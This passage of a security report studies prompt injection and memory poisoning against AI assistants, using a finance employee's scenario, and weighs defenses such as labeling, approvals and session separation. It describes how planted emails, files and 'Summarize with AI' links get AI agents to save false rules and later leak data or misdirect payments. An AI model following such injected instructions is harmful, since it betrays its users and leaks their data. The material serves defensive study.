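| **Tool Filter** | AgentDojo, GPT-4o (Costa and colleagues) | 20, compared with 152 undefended | Can fail tasks that need a removed tool |
| **Destination list** | EchoLeak (Ravia) | Bypassed | Blocks legitimate addresses missing from the list |
| **Approval of every consequential action** | AgentDojo, o3-mini (Kolluri and colleagues) | None, assuming perfect reviewers | Only 24.3% of tasks finished without an approval |
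| **Twelve popular defenses** | Adaptive attacks in 2025 (Kurakin and colleagues) | Over 90% | Varies by defense |
| **FIDES** | AgentDojo, GPT-4o (Costa and colleagues) | None | Completion down 16 to 46 points |
| **CaMeL on each agent** | Multi-agent AgentDojo, five models (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 0.2%, compared with 12.9% undefended | Completion down 21.6 points on AssetOpsBench |
| **Multi-CaMeL** | Same tests | None | A further 3.2 points on AssetOpsBench |
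| **PRUDENTIA** | AgentDojo, o3-mini (Kolluri and colleagues) | None, assuming perfect reviewers | 59.1% of tasks finished without an approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES |

### Can better models solve the problem?

Recent models resist attacks far better than those of 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By fall 2026, according to Kurakin and colleagues, attacks from the contest worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, even without the CaMeL defense.

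A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 150 attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.995¹⁵⁰, or about 53%. This calculation is only illustrative because real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from failures, and some tasks are harder to attack than others.

Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this kind of persistence with teams of AI agents that searched together for successful attacks. The teams had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked another copy of itself, the defending model resisted in 66 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10, and the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each resisted in one.

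The attacker's strength made a large difference. Limited to 150 attempts, three weaker Gemini models never broke Gemini 4 Argon's resistance, but Argon itself broke it in 13 scenarios. A defense that holds today could fail when attackers get a better model.

These results don't measure the risk of a finished product, because the researchers turned off the defenses that Google runs outside the model and let the attacker see how the target responded. They also chose harmless actions as goals, so a model couldn't refuse just because a request looked dangerous. In a separate test with Google's external defenses on, a different attacker succeeded against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts.

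General ability doesn't guarantee resistance to attacks either. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two, and Kurakin and colleagues found that capable open-weight models resisted poorly. Maya's company therefore needs test results for the exact model and product it uses. More results may come from a three-week public bounty on attacks against production agents, which *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes as the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far.

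*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a company should treat the model as untrusted and enforce its rules in separate software. These rules apply whether a harmful action comes from an attacker, an ordinary mistake or the model's own aims. The paper also predicts that persistent attackers will always get past defenses inside the model, but nobody has proved this.

Enforcement outside the model works only if someone writes the right policy, labels the data correctly and makes sure no action bypasses the checks. Supporters of this approach accept that a more resistant model leaves less for these checks to catch, but Kurakin and colleagues conclude that companies shouldn't rely only on training the model.

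The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much protection a company needs beyond a well-trained model. A resistant model and a classifier may be enough for low-stakes work, such as a summary that only Maya reads. The results against persistent attackers justify enforcement outside the model for contracts and invoices, because one successful malicious email can permanently leak a document.

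### Separate sessions for Maya's work

Maya's company buys its assistant from a vendor, so it can't rebuild it around CaMeL or FIDES. It can ask the vendor to limit which connectors are available in each session and to enforce those limits outside the model. Three kinds of session would keep the five paths she needs and close the rest:

| Session | Can read | Can send through |
|---|---|---|
| **Prepare a brief** | All four systems | Nothing |
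| **Answer a supplier** | Gmail, SharePoint, invoices | Gmail, after Maya's approval |
| **Answer a colleague** | Slack, SharePoint | Slack |

Tuesday's request would become two sessions, one for the brief and one for the reply. The brief session can safely read the Slack thread about the late delivery because it cannot send the thread to the supplier. For this to hold, the vendor must also turn off web browsing and stop the assistant's window from loading outside images in every session.

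The supplier session still has all three parts of Willison's combination, so it needs tighter limits. Maya should choose the supplier before the assistant reads any email. Ordinary software can then restrict the session to that supplier's invoices and contract folder, and to addresses the finance team has already verified. If an email from the supplier contains a request for a competitor's contract, the assistant can't open that contract.

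Separate sessions protect Maya only if they don't share untrusted text. Her assistant has one memory store for all four connectors, so an instruction it saves while preparing a brief could reappear when it answers a supplier.

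## Assess how long a poisoned memory can influence the agent

A false preference that the assistant saves while preparing a brief can do harm only in a later session in which the assistant can send messages. To judge this risk, a reviewer needs to know how often an agent saves, retrieves and acts on such an entry, and how long the entry keeps influencing the agent.

### How memory carries text between sessions

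Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, express the process in two formulas. The first gives the memory after a session:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

Here M is the memory before the session. U is the user's input, which includes the request and any document, web page or email that comes with it. W selects what to save, and ∪ adds it to the existing entries. The second formula gives the response in a later session:

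y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

U′ is the new input, and R selects the stored entries to use with it. The model, G, reads both and produces y, which may be an answer or an action. The supplier's email is part of U, which doesn't appear in the second formula, so deleting the email afterward doesn't change y.

The attack has to succeed at three steps, so its overall chance is a product:

P(attack) = P(write) × P(retrieve, once written) × P(act, once retrieved)

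If each step worked half the time, the attack would succeed in one later session out of eight.

Many systems also merge, rewrite or delete entries, so *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general formula in which each session updates the whole memory. A merge can itself do damage. If the assistant keeps only the newest bank account for each supplier, a false account number will replace the correct one.

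### Why an agent may trust a memory more than an email

The assistant receives the supplier's email as a mail search result, with the sender's name attached. Many defenses look for malicious instructions in tool results like this one, but they may no longer apply once the assistant has saved a sentence from the email. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) explains that stored text returns in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's context. Models give these instructions high priority, partly because developers train them to.

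The assistant may also have stored the supplier's request as Maya's own preference, with nothing in the note to show the model that it came from an outsider.

*When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, demonstrates the whole process. The team built a travel chatbot with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for creating agents. At the end of each session, the service uses a model to summarize the conversation, then adds the summary to the agent's instructions in later sessions. In their test, a user gave the chatbot a link to a malicious web page. The chatbot answered normally, but the page's hidden instructions ended up in the summary. When the user returned several days later to book a trip, the chatbot made the booking and silently sent its details to the attacker.

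Unit 42 ran its demonstration with Amazon's optional protection against prompt attacks turned off. Amazon replied that turning it on would effectively prevent the attack, and Unit 42 agreed that it can stop this particular attack. Unit 42 did not consider the issue a flaw in Amazon's service. The demonstration shows how the attack works but not how often it would succeed.

### ZombieAgent and the order of memory and connectors

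An attacker can do more with an assistant that has both memory and connectors. In *ZombieAgent*, Radware, the company that found ShadowLeak, describes its attacks on ChatGPT. ChatGPT could read connected accounts such as Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub, and its memory was on by default.

OpenAI had already partly separated connectors from memory. Once ChatGPT used a connector, it could not use memory in the same chat, which kept a malicious email from writing to memory directly. ChatGPT also could not open an attacker's web address that it found in memory. But it could still read its memory first and use a connector afterward, and a file that the user shared could also change the memory.

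In the demonstration, the user shared a malicious file once, and ChatGPT saved two rules from it. One made ChatGPT follow instructions in an email from the attacker every time the user sent a message. The other made it save any sensitive information the user mentioned. From then on, ChatGPT leaked data before answering each question, even in new chats.

The first rule pointed to an email still in the mailbox, so deleting that email might have stopped the leak. The false preference in Maya's memory would be harder to disable because it contains the outside address itself.

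Radware also showed how the attack could spread without using memory. A malicious email made ChatGPT collect addresses from the user's inbox and pass them to the attacker's server, which then sent the same email to each address. In another test, the researchers altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

According to SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT*, Radware reported the flaws on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI released a fix 81 days later, on December 16. Radware names no victims and doesn't say how many days or sessions its test of the stored rules covered.

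### How often agents save planted text

Pulipaka and colleagues call their attack sleeper memory poisoning because the false memory does nothing until a later conversation. They tested six models with 700 pairs of documents and attacker goals. The documents included news articles, legal filings, computer code and financial transcripts. The goal was to influence the assistant's answers in 500 pairs, for example by making it favor a brand, and its actions in the other 200, such as where it uploads files. The researchers had AI models refine a reusable attack text by trial and error, then combined it with each goal.

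When GPT-5.5 itself decided what to save, it stored the false memory in 99.8% of the cases about answers and 91.5% of those about actions. When a separate memory manager decided, the rates fell to 75% and 46.5%. The design of the memory system therefore affects how often an agent stores false memories, as does the choice of model.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% of the false memories aimed at its answers but very few of those aimed at its actions. The paper's text reports 15 of 200, while its results table reports 6.5%, which would be 13. The other models saved between 67% and 97% of the false memories aimed at actions.

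The researchers also tried 25 attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in their experiments, so this result shows the method works on finished products but doesn't give a typical success rate.

In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) tested two complete agents, OpenClaw and Claude Code. They combined each of 30 harmless quiz questions with each of four malicious rules. The rules told the agent to disclose information when it later sent an email, created a calendar event, edited a document or filled out a form. They presented each combination as plain text, an image and a PDF, for a total of 360 samples.

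OpenClaw saved the rule in 73.7% of trials and Claude Code in 66.9%. Both ran on DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the Claude Code result does not measure how Anthropic's own models behave. Plain text was the most effective format, with rates of 99.4% on OpenClaw and 91.4% on Claude Code. The rates for images were 54.5% and 47.5%. The researchers suggest that agents are more likely to treat images and PDFs as untrusted because reading them requires an extra tool.

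They also tested a safety reminder, placed before and after each request, that told the agent not to save rules from outside sources unless the user confirmed them. In the calendar tests, OpenClaw stopped saving rules from images and PDFs but still saved 66.7% of those in plain text. Claude Code still saved 84.4% of the plain-text rules.

### How often a saved memory leads to action

To test what happens after a false memory is saved, Pulipaka and colleagues started new conversations without the original document. They used 400 of the goals and made half of the new requests related to the false memory. In the tests of actions, the memory manager retrieved the false memory for 94% to 98% of related requests, but only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. A false preference about meeting briefs would thus probably be retrieved when Maya asks for a brief, but not when she asks about her holiday allowance.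 Some systems load every saved memory into every session, so the false preference would be present for both requests.

Once a false memory was in the context for a related task, the models acted on it 60% to 89% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, which was still high. Its main protection was that it rarely saved the memory. Multiplying its three rates gives 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60, or about 3.7%. The reported combined rates for related actions ranged from 3% to 66% across the six models.

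Huang and colleagues found that a rule in memory caused a disclosure in 55.5% of later-session trials on OpenClaw and 81.7% on Claude Code. Their safety reminder also told the agent to ask before disclosing anything because of a stored rule, but this had almost no effect. In the calendar tests, the attack's later-session success rate stayed at 96.7% on Claude Code and fell from 97.8% to 96.7% on OpenClaw. A company that adds such a reminder would still have to look for rules its agents had already saved.

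These results only partly support the idea that agents trust memories more than documents. On Claude Code, the rule caused a disclosure in an average of 32% of trials in the session where the agent first read it, compared with 81.7% in the later session. On OpenClaw, the average was 61% in the first session and 55.5% in the later one. The user also asked for different things in the two sessions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of trust.

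### Trojan Hippo after 100 harmless sessions

Das and colleagues' Trojan Hippo attack leaves a much longer gap between the memory write and the action. Their simulated email assistant read one malicious email, then completed up to 100 harmless sessions before the user brought up a sensitive subject, such as taxes, health or a legal dispute. The attack succeeded if the assistant then emailed the attacker all the personal details in the user's message.

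The researchers compared four types of memory. An explicit list holds notes that the assistant chooses to save. Mem0, an open-source memory system, extracts facts from conversations and reconciles them with older ones. A third type searches pieces of past conversations. The fourth, a sliding window, keeps the most recent text and drops the oldest. Each percentage for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini comes from 60 runs in which the sensitive subject came up after 100 harmless sessions.

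| Memory type | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explicit list** | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| **Extracted facts (Mem0)** | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| **Search of past conversations** | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| **Sliding window** | 100% | 60% | 35% |
| **No memory** | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The last row confirms that memory carried the attack from one session to another. No type of memory was safest for every model. When the memory was an explicit list, the attack rarely succeeded against GPT-5-mini but usually succeeded against Gemini. GPT-5 is probably more vulnerable than its results suggest, because the researchers attacked it with emails they had refined against GPT-5-mini.

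For Gemini, the attack's success rate was high right after the malicious email and did not steadily decline over 100 sessions. However, it depended heavily on the order of the harmless sessions. When the researchers shuffled that order 20 times with the sliding window, the attack succeeded every time in 14 orders and much less often in the other six. An average can therefore hide large differences between users with similar histories.

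These figures are for an assistant without memory defenses. The restrictions that Das and colleagues tested reduced most of the rates to between 0% and 5%.

### Results on newer models

All the models above are older than the ones companies are adopting now. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) tested six models, most of them recent, in late November 2026. Each acted as a back-office assistant in five runs of 60 sessions. The assistant read documents containing 150 planted items in total, and 1 to 40 sessions later it received requests that depended on them.

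| Model | Planted items that later caused a wrong action, without a defense |
|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | 2% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 23% |
| **GPT-6.1 Terra** | 28% |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 41% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5.5** | 43% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 93% |

Most of the difference arose when the model decided what to save. Once a planted item was in memory, it usually succeeded. The five models other than Llama saved something from 34 of 290 documents containing blunt instructions, compared with 132 of 250 containing plain statements that resembled ordinary business information.

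The type of planted item also mattered. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never carried out a planted instruction to send copies to an outside address. But when the user had never supplied a detail such as a bank account or billing contact, the planted value succeeded in 86% of cases. For Maya, a false account number for a new supplier may therefore be more dangerous than an instruction to copy her briefs. The result for instructions is incomplete, because Sonnet returned an empty reply to 20 of the documents containing them, and the test counted each as a decision to save nothing without recording why the reply was empty.

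Motwani planted simple, fixed texts without tailoring them to any model, so the rates are a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. Motwani also warns against using the rates to rank the models. The rates do show that newer models remain vulnerable and that at least one can resist this set of attacks almost completely.

### Why the success rates can't be ranked

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 100% in one study and Claude Code's 81.7% in another do not show that Gemini 3.1 Pro is more vulnerable, because the studies used different models and addressed different questions.

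| Study | Attacker's goal | What the rate counts | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Das and colleagues** | Get the assistant to email personal details | Complete attacks after 100 harmless sessions | The assistant's instructions, tools and memory design |
| **Pulipaka and colleagues** | Influence answers or actions | Each step separately, plus a combined rate | Whether earlier test attacks saved a memory |
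| **Huang and colleagues** | Get the agent to disclose information during office tasks | Writes and later disclosures, in separate trials | Nothing about the particular agent, and no feedback from it |
| **Motwani** | Cause a wrong payment or misdirected data | Planted items that succeeded at any later point | No feedback; the texts are fixed |

Claude Code's later-session success rate (81.7%) is higher than its write rate (66.9%), so the two can't be percentages of the same set of attacks. If every later-session trial began with the rule already in memory, the whole attack would succeed about 55% of the time (0.669 × 0.817). The same calculation gives about 41% for OpenClaw. These estimates are closer to what Das and colleagues measured, though the other differences remain.

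An attacker's knowledge can also change the result. Das and colleagues used an automated search to revise each attack email for up to 40 rounds, while Huang and colleagues assumed an attacker who could only publish a document and wait. Earlier attacks assumed even more access. AgentPoison altered the agent's memory or knowledge base directly, and in MINJA the attacker sent the agent queries as a user. As with ShadowLeak, an attacker could practice on a personal account, so the results for informed attackers are relevant to Maya's company.

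### Attempts outside the laboratory

Businesses have already tried to promote themselves by influencing AI assistants' memories. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts from 31 real companies, including health and finance companies and a security vendor.

The attempts used links with labels such as "Summarize with AI." Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complied, it could favor that company weeks later when the user asked for advice. A finance employee such as Maya might then get a biased comparison of suppliers with no sign that anything was wrong.

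Unlike a malicious email, this method delivers the request to the assistant as if the user had typed it, so a system that distrusts only emails and web pages could miss it.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many assistants saved the instruction. It found that the method's effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported attacks no longer worked on Copilot. None of the 50 examples was an attempt to steal data, but free tools for creating such links let anyone use the method, including people with worse aims than advertising.

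### Does the influence last indefinitely?

Some products, such as Copilot, keep a saved entry until the user removes it. Others set a limit. Amazon Bedrock Agents lets developers choose how long to keep memories, up to 365 days. But an entry can remain in storage after it stops affecting the agent, because newer information may replace it in search results or the model may ignore it.

Das and colleagues tested a gap of 100 sessions, the longest in these experiments. If Maya started five sessions each workday, she would reach 100 in four weeks. Unless the assistant copies the malicious text into newer messages, the sliding window must eventually drop it, and the attack's 100% success rate against that type of memory must then fall.

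Other studies found that the influence weakens. In tests of up to 60 sessions, Yang and colleagues saw it decline in four of five memory systems and hold steady at about 15% of tasks in the fifth. Huang and colleagues retested stored rules after one, three and five harmless interactions. Their figures point to some decline, although they concluded that there was no general one. After five interactions, the success rate was lower in all eight combinations of agent and task, and the average fell from 80% to 67%. Some of the drops were tiny, but the form attack's success rate on Claude Code fell from 86.7% to 50%.

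A poisoned entry can remain harmful even when a large memory dilutes it. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) still found corruption rates of 39% to 44% in a test with 500 stored records. Useful memories also became harder to find, so filling the memory with harmless records would be a poor defense. Another paper with the same main title, *MemPoison* (2026), reports that its attack remained effective after 40 rounds of harmless conversation, even when the system merged, updated or discarded memories.

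Some products can store a poisoned memory indefinitely, but nobody has shown that it can influence an agent indefinitely. The memory can affect the agent until someone deletes it, the system discards or replaces it, or the agent stops retrieving or following it, and the timing of these events is unpredictable.

The risk to Maya depends more on how many relevant tasks she does than on how many days pass. The false preference about briefs could take effect every time she prepares for a meeting. A false bank account for a supplier she pays once a quarter might do nothing for three months, then misdirect a large payment the first time the assistant uses it. No experiment described here covers a wait that long, so a reviewer who finds an old, seemingly harmless entry should still check where it came from.

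## Restrict what memory can store and set off

The simplest way to keep a false bank account number out of an assistant's memory is to give the assistant no memory. If the company wants memory, it can intervene when the assistant saves an entry, retrieves one, or is about to act on one.

### Does Maya's assistant need memory?

The assistant can look up again everything it needed for Maya's brief and her reply to the supplier. Memory mainly adds her preferences, such as one-page briefs, and a record of earlier conversations. She could type the preferences into standing instructions that the model can't change.

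*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without a store of knowledge from earlier agents. On telecom troubleshooting, the stored knowledge raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score by about 14 points and Kimi K2.5's by 11. It made no detectable difference on banking tasks, probably because the agents could already find what they needed in well-indexed documents. Maya's work is closer to the banking tasks, although the experiment tested shared knowledge rather than one person's preferences.

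### What administrators can set

In several products, an administrator can turn memory off for a whole organization. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes this switch for Claude's Team and Enterprise plans. Memory is on by default for members of most organizations created since October 31, 2026, while members of older ones have to turn it on themselves. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, memory is on by default, and an administrator can turn it off for everyone or for particular users.

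Turning memory off doesn't always delete existing entries. When the owner of a ChatGPT Business workspace turns memory off, ChatGPT deletes the members' saved memories, according to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*. Claude and Copilot stop using saved entries but keep them, so a poisoned entry can take effect again if someone turns memory back on. Claude's users can't view or delete their entries while their organization has memory turned off, so Maya would have to delete hers beforehand.

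Finer controls are less common. Microsoft states that administrators can't restrict what type of information Copilot saves, and that the retention rules they set for other data don't apply to its memory. Some organizations that use Claude can set a retention period, and Claude deletes any entry that hasn't changed within it. Claude also never saves financial account numbers, even on request, which should keep out a supplier's false account number. Google's *Manage Gemini in Workspace conversation history settings* describes a setting that lets administrators delete inactive conversations after 90, 540 or 1,080 days, but it doesn't cover saved memories.

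### Four defenses against Trojan Hippo

The Trojan Hippo attack has to get its text into memory, bring it back in a later session and make the assistant send an email. Das and colleagues tested four defenses, each of which interrupts one of these steps:

1. **Store only the user's messages.** The software discards the assistant's answers and everything its tools return, so the attacker's email never enters memory. This doesn't work for an explicit list, because a hijacked model can call the memory tool itself.
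2. **Store nothing after reading untrusted content.** When the assistant opens the inbox, the software sets a flag and ignores every attempt to write to memory until the session ends.
3. **Cap each entry at 80 characters.** Successful attack emails were typically more than five times as long. The cap tends to separate the condition, such as a mention of taxes, from the instruction to send data, so the assistant may retrieve one without the other.
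4. **Label memories and block sending.** Reading the inbox makes a session tainted, and so does retrieving a tainted memory. Everything the assistant saves in a tainted session gets the same label, and the software blocks all sending until the session ends.

The results below are for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a searchable store of past conversations. The attack followed 100 harmless sessions, and the utility scores come from ordinary tasks with no attack.

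| Defense | Attack success | Mean utility | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| **Only the user's messages** | 5% | 89% | 70% |
| **Nothing after untrusted content** | 5% | 71% | 0% |
| **80-character cap** | 30% | 89% | 88% |
| **Labels and blocked sending** | 0% | 71% | 0% |
| **No memory at all** | 5% | 18% | 0% |

The attack also succeeded in 5% of runs without any memory, so the 5% success rate that remained under two of the defenses may not have come from memory. The cap was the weakest defense. It had no effect with an explicit list, where the attack succeeded 85% of the time. The false preference about Maya's briefs would easily fit in 80 characters, as would a bank account number.

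An agent that stores only the user's messages in memory would still store requests from the "Summarize with AI" links that Microsoft found, because those requests arrive as if the user had written them.

### Why one failed task makes the harmonic mean zero

Das and colleagues measured seven types of task. The ordinary mean adds the seven success rates and divides by seven, so six good results can hide one complete failure. The harmonic mean is

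H = 7 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₇)

where each x is one success rate. As any rate approaches zero, its fraction grows without limit and H falls to zero.

When the assistant stored only the user's messages, its success at recalling its own earlier suggestions fell from 95% to 25%. If it had completed all the other tasks, the mean would be 6.25/7, or 89%, and the harmonic mean would be 7/(6 + 4), or 70%, both of which match the table.

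Two defenses each have a mean of 71%, which five perfect results and two complete failures would produce, but they break different tasks. One stops the assistant from storing anything after it reads email, so it can't recall facts from that session or use them in a later reply. The other stops it from sending anything from a tainted session, so it can still recall those facts but can't answer the email.

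For Maya, the rules would have these effects:

| Maya's request | Defenses that break it |
|---|---|
| Follow a preference she stated in a session without email | None |
| Recall the negotiating plan the assistant proposed last week | Only the user's messages |
| Recall a discount limit she mentioned after the assistant had opened her mail | Nothing after untrusted content |
| Recall a long list of contract conditions she dictated | 80-character cap, in part |
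| Send a reply to the supplier's email | Labels and blocked sending |

The last of these would be less of a drawback for her than the benchmark suggests, because the separate sending service recommended earlier would send the reply once she approved it.

### Filters miss records that become harmful later

A filter can check each record before the assistant saves it. *MemPoison*, the benchmark by Gao, Xia and colleagues, shows that the filter's effectiveness depends heavily on whether the harm is visible at that moment. Its 1,227 cases fall into three groups. Some records are harmful on their own, such as a false address for a company system. Others are harmful only in combination, such as one record saying that a supplier has two bank accounts, another saying that the newer account clears payments faster, and a third giving the newer account's number. The rest have no effect until the assistant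 is given a particular task, such as the month-end report.

The table gives the share of cases in which the agent produced the attacker's intended answer, averaged over ten models.

| Defense | Harmful alone | Harmful in combination | Harmful after a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| **Consistency check before saving** | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| **A model judges each record before saving** | 12% | 22% | 19% |
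| **Lower ranking for unreliable sources** | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| **Several defenses together** | 4% | 12% | 14% |

The consistency check stopped nearly 90% of the corruption from single records but only a little over half from combinations. Each fragment in a combination looks like an ordinary fact, so a filter strict enough to reject it would also reject useful information. In 39% of the combination cases, the fragments got past the filters but the agent didn't retrieve them all together. When it did retrieve them together, the attack succeeded 84% of the time.

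Gao, Xia and colleagues call this a structural blind spot. The filters are still worth having, since the consistency check reduced even triggered harm by almost two-thirds. The newest models tested were from the GPT-5 generation, so the rates may differ for current models.

Filters seem to have little effect on accuracy or token use when nobody is attacking. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four memory defenses on long, harmless conversations and found no detectable loss of accuracy. Running all four together used 4.5% more tokens. However, two of them, sanitization and a source check, never blocked anything, so these results don't show whether they would stop an attack. A third, which reviewed memories at retrieval, withheld at least one memory on 15% of questions. An audit of 50 of these removals found only two justified.

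### Ranking, expiry and separate stores

At retrieval, the software can rank memories from trusted sources higher. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a ranking that added a score for the source to a score for relevance, and found no statistically significant difference from having no defense (p = 0.80). In *MemPoison*, a similar ranking also did little against single records and triggered ones. It reduced harm from attacks split across several records from 52% to 17%, probably because ranking each fragment lower makes it less likely that all of them will be retrieved together.

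An expiry date limits how long a poisoned entry can stay in memory, but it doesn't stop one that takes effect the next day. It also removes useful facts. Motwani had entries from outside sources expire after 20 sessions, as part of a larger defense. With that defense in place and no attacker, three models lacked a detail in 1% to 4% of requests, up from none. If Maya starts five sessions a day, 20 sessions last four workdays. To keep the details of a supplier she pays once a quarter, entries would have to last more than three months, and a false account number could do harm for just as long.

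Claude's retention period runs from an entry's last update, so an entry that keeps changing may never expire.

Giving each connector its own memory store could prevent a note from Gmail from reappearing when the assistant answers a colleague in Slack. But Maya's supplier session uses Gmail, SharePoint and invoices, so it would have to read several stores at once. A separate store for each supplier would suit her better, because one supplier's email could then affect only work on that supplier.

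Claude's projects come close to this. Each has its own memory, but by default Claude can also use that memory in chats outside the project. To separate it fully, Maya would have to turn off "Use account memory" in each project.

None of the experiments described here tested separate stores, so the advice to use them doesn't rest on measured results. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) advises companies to define narrowly what an agent may save, record each entry's source and check entries after the agent saves them. The experiments didn't test these measures either.

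### What the information-flow proof assumes

Das and colleagues proved that labeling memory entries and blocking sending from tainted sessions stops the Trojan Hippo attack. The assistant saves the attacker's text after reading the inbox, so the memory entry gets a tainted label. Retrieving that entry taints the later session, and the software allows sending only from untainted sessions, so the assistant can't send the email the attacker wants.

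The proof assumes that every tool that brings in outside text taints the session, and that the list of blocked tools covers every way to send data out. For Maya, that list would have to include Slack posts, payment requests and loading outside images. The proof also assumes that labels survive whenever the assistant rewrites its memory. The proof covers only sending data out, so a tainted memory could still put a false figure in a brief that Maya reads and acts on.

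A software bug can break the first assumption. When Jiang and colleagues ran this defense on another model, GLM-5, two of 20 attacks succeeded with each of two memory types. They traced the problem to the benchmark's code, where the email search tool marked the session as untrusted in one component but the email sending tool checked a different one. The proof still holds for the intended design. The logs don't show whether memory triggered the emails sent in those attacks.

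A label can also disappear when the agent summarizes. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites a malicious web page in its own words, which makes the note look like the agent's own. A check of the wording would find nothing wrong. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore proposes that software set each entry's permissions based on the platform's record of its source, regardless of the entry's wording.

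### Show the labels or enforce them

A company could show the model where each memory came from and let it decide. Motwani compared this with enforcement in the back-office test described earlier. The test treated entries from the user as trusted and anything the agent saved after reading an outside document in the same session as untrusted.

When the six models could see these labels, planted items succeeded in no more than 1% of cases for four of them. The rate was 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama 4 Maverick, which used untrusted memories almost every time it had nothing better. A company may not know in advance how its model will behave, and an update can change that.

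Enforcement removed most of this difference. If a payment or message depended on an untrusted value, the software showed the user the value and its source and asked for confirmation. No planted item succeeded on five models, even though the simulated user approved one bad request in ten. On Llama, 5% succeeded, all through those mistaken approvals. When the simulated user approved half of the bad requests, Llama's rate rose to 15%.

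With no attacker, the agents completed 86% of the 105 requests with a known answer correctly without involving the user, whichever model they used. The other 14% came from the test's 15 legitimate outside facts, each of which required one question or confirmation the first time the agent needed it. After that, the fact counted as the user's own. Maya would therefore have to answer about once for each new supplier detail, not once for each payment.

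When labels were not enforced, the cautious models questioned users more often. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed only 70% to 75% of requests without asking the user. When the software merged the user's answer with an older untrusted entry, the result became untrusted, so the model asked again. The enforced version avoided this by never merging trusted and untrusted entries.

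The simulated user always answered the agent's open questions correctly, but Maya might look up a supplier's account number in her mailbox, find the false one, and give it to the assistant, which would then store it as trusted. The test also didn't include planted texts adapted to the defense.

### PerMIT and approval of exact values

PerMIT goes further and, like CaMeL, hides untrusted text from the planning model. Suppose a supplier's email contains a new account number, and Maya later asks for a payment request to that supplier:

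1. The software stores the email as untrusted. The planning model learns only that the tool ran.
2. The planning model asks for the supplier's account number. A quarantined model searches the untrusted memory.
3. The planning model receives a handle instead of the number and puts it in the payment request.
4. The software stops the request and shows Maya the exact number, its source and the tool that would receive it.
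5. If she accepts, the software sends that number and saves a trusted copy for use with the same tool. If she rejects it, the request doesn't go out.

A language model can take Maya's place in the fourth step, though its judgment may be worse than hers.

Jiang and colleagues proved two theorems about this design, and the proof checker Lean verified the core for a single user. The first, Action Integrity, guarantees that every value reaching a sensitive tool is one the user typed or approved for that tool. The second, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs with the same user input and the same random choices but different untrusted memories:

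D₁ = D₂ ⟹ B₁ = B₂

Here D is the complete record of what the software displayed and what the user decided, and B is the agent's behavior. Whenever D is the same, B is the same, so hidden text can influence the agent only through something shown on the approval screen.

Both theorems assume that the software labels sources correctly, never alters stored entries and displays them accurately. The first also assumes that people don't approve values by mistake. An approval covers a value and a tool, but not the purpose, so once Maya has approved an account number for payment requests, the agent may use it again in a payment meant for a different supplier.

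In the Trojan Hippo benchmark, no attack succeeded against PerMIT on any of seven models, including GPT-5.5, when a perfect user or a language model decided what to approve. When the gate approved everything, the attack success rate was 0% to 10% on the four models tested, so hiding the text provided much of the protection. Jiang and colleagues did not test attacks tailored to the models that made the approvals and leave that for future work.

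With a perfect user, the four main models' harmonic means ranged from 86% to 96%, so no type of task failed completely. When each model judged its own requests, the harmonic means ranged from 79% to 90%, and the models wrongly rejected 9% to 14% of harmless values. Smaller models did worse as judges. One wrongly rejected 32% of Kimi K2.5's harmless values and reduced Kimi's harmonic mean from 90% to 50%. Nobody measured how long human approvals take.

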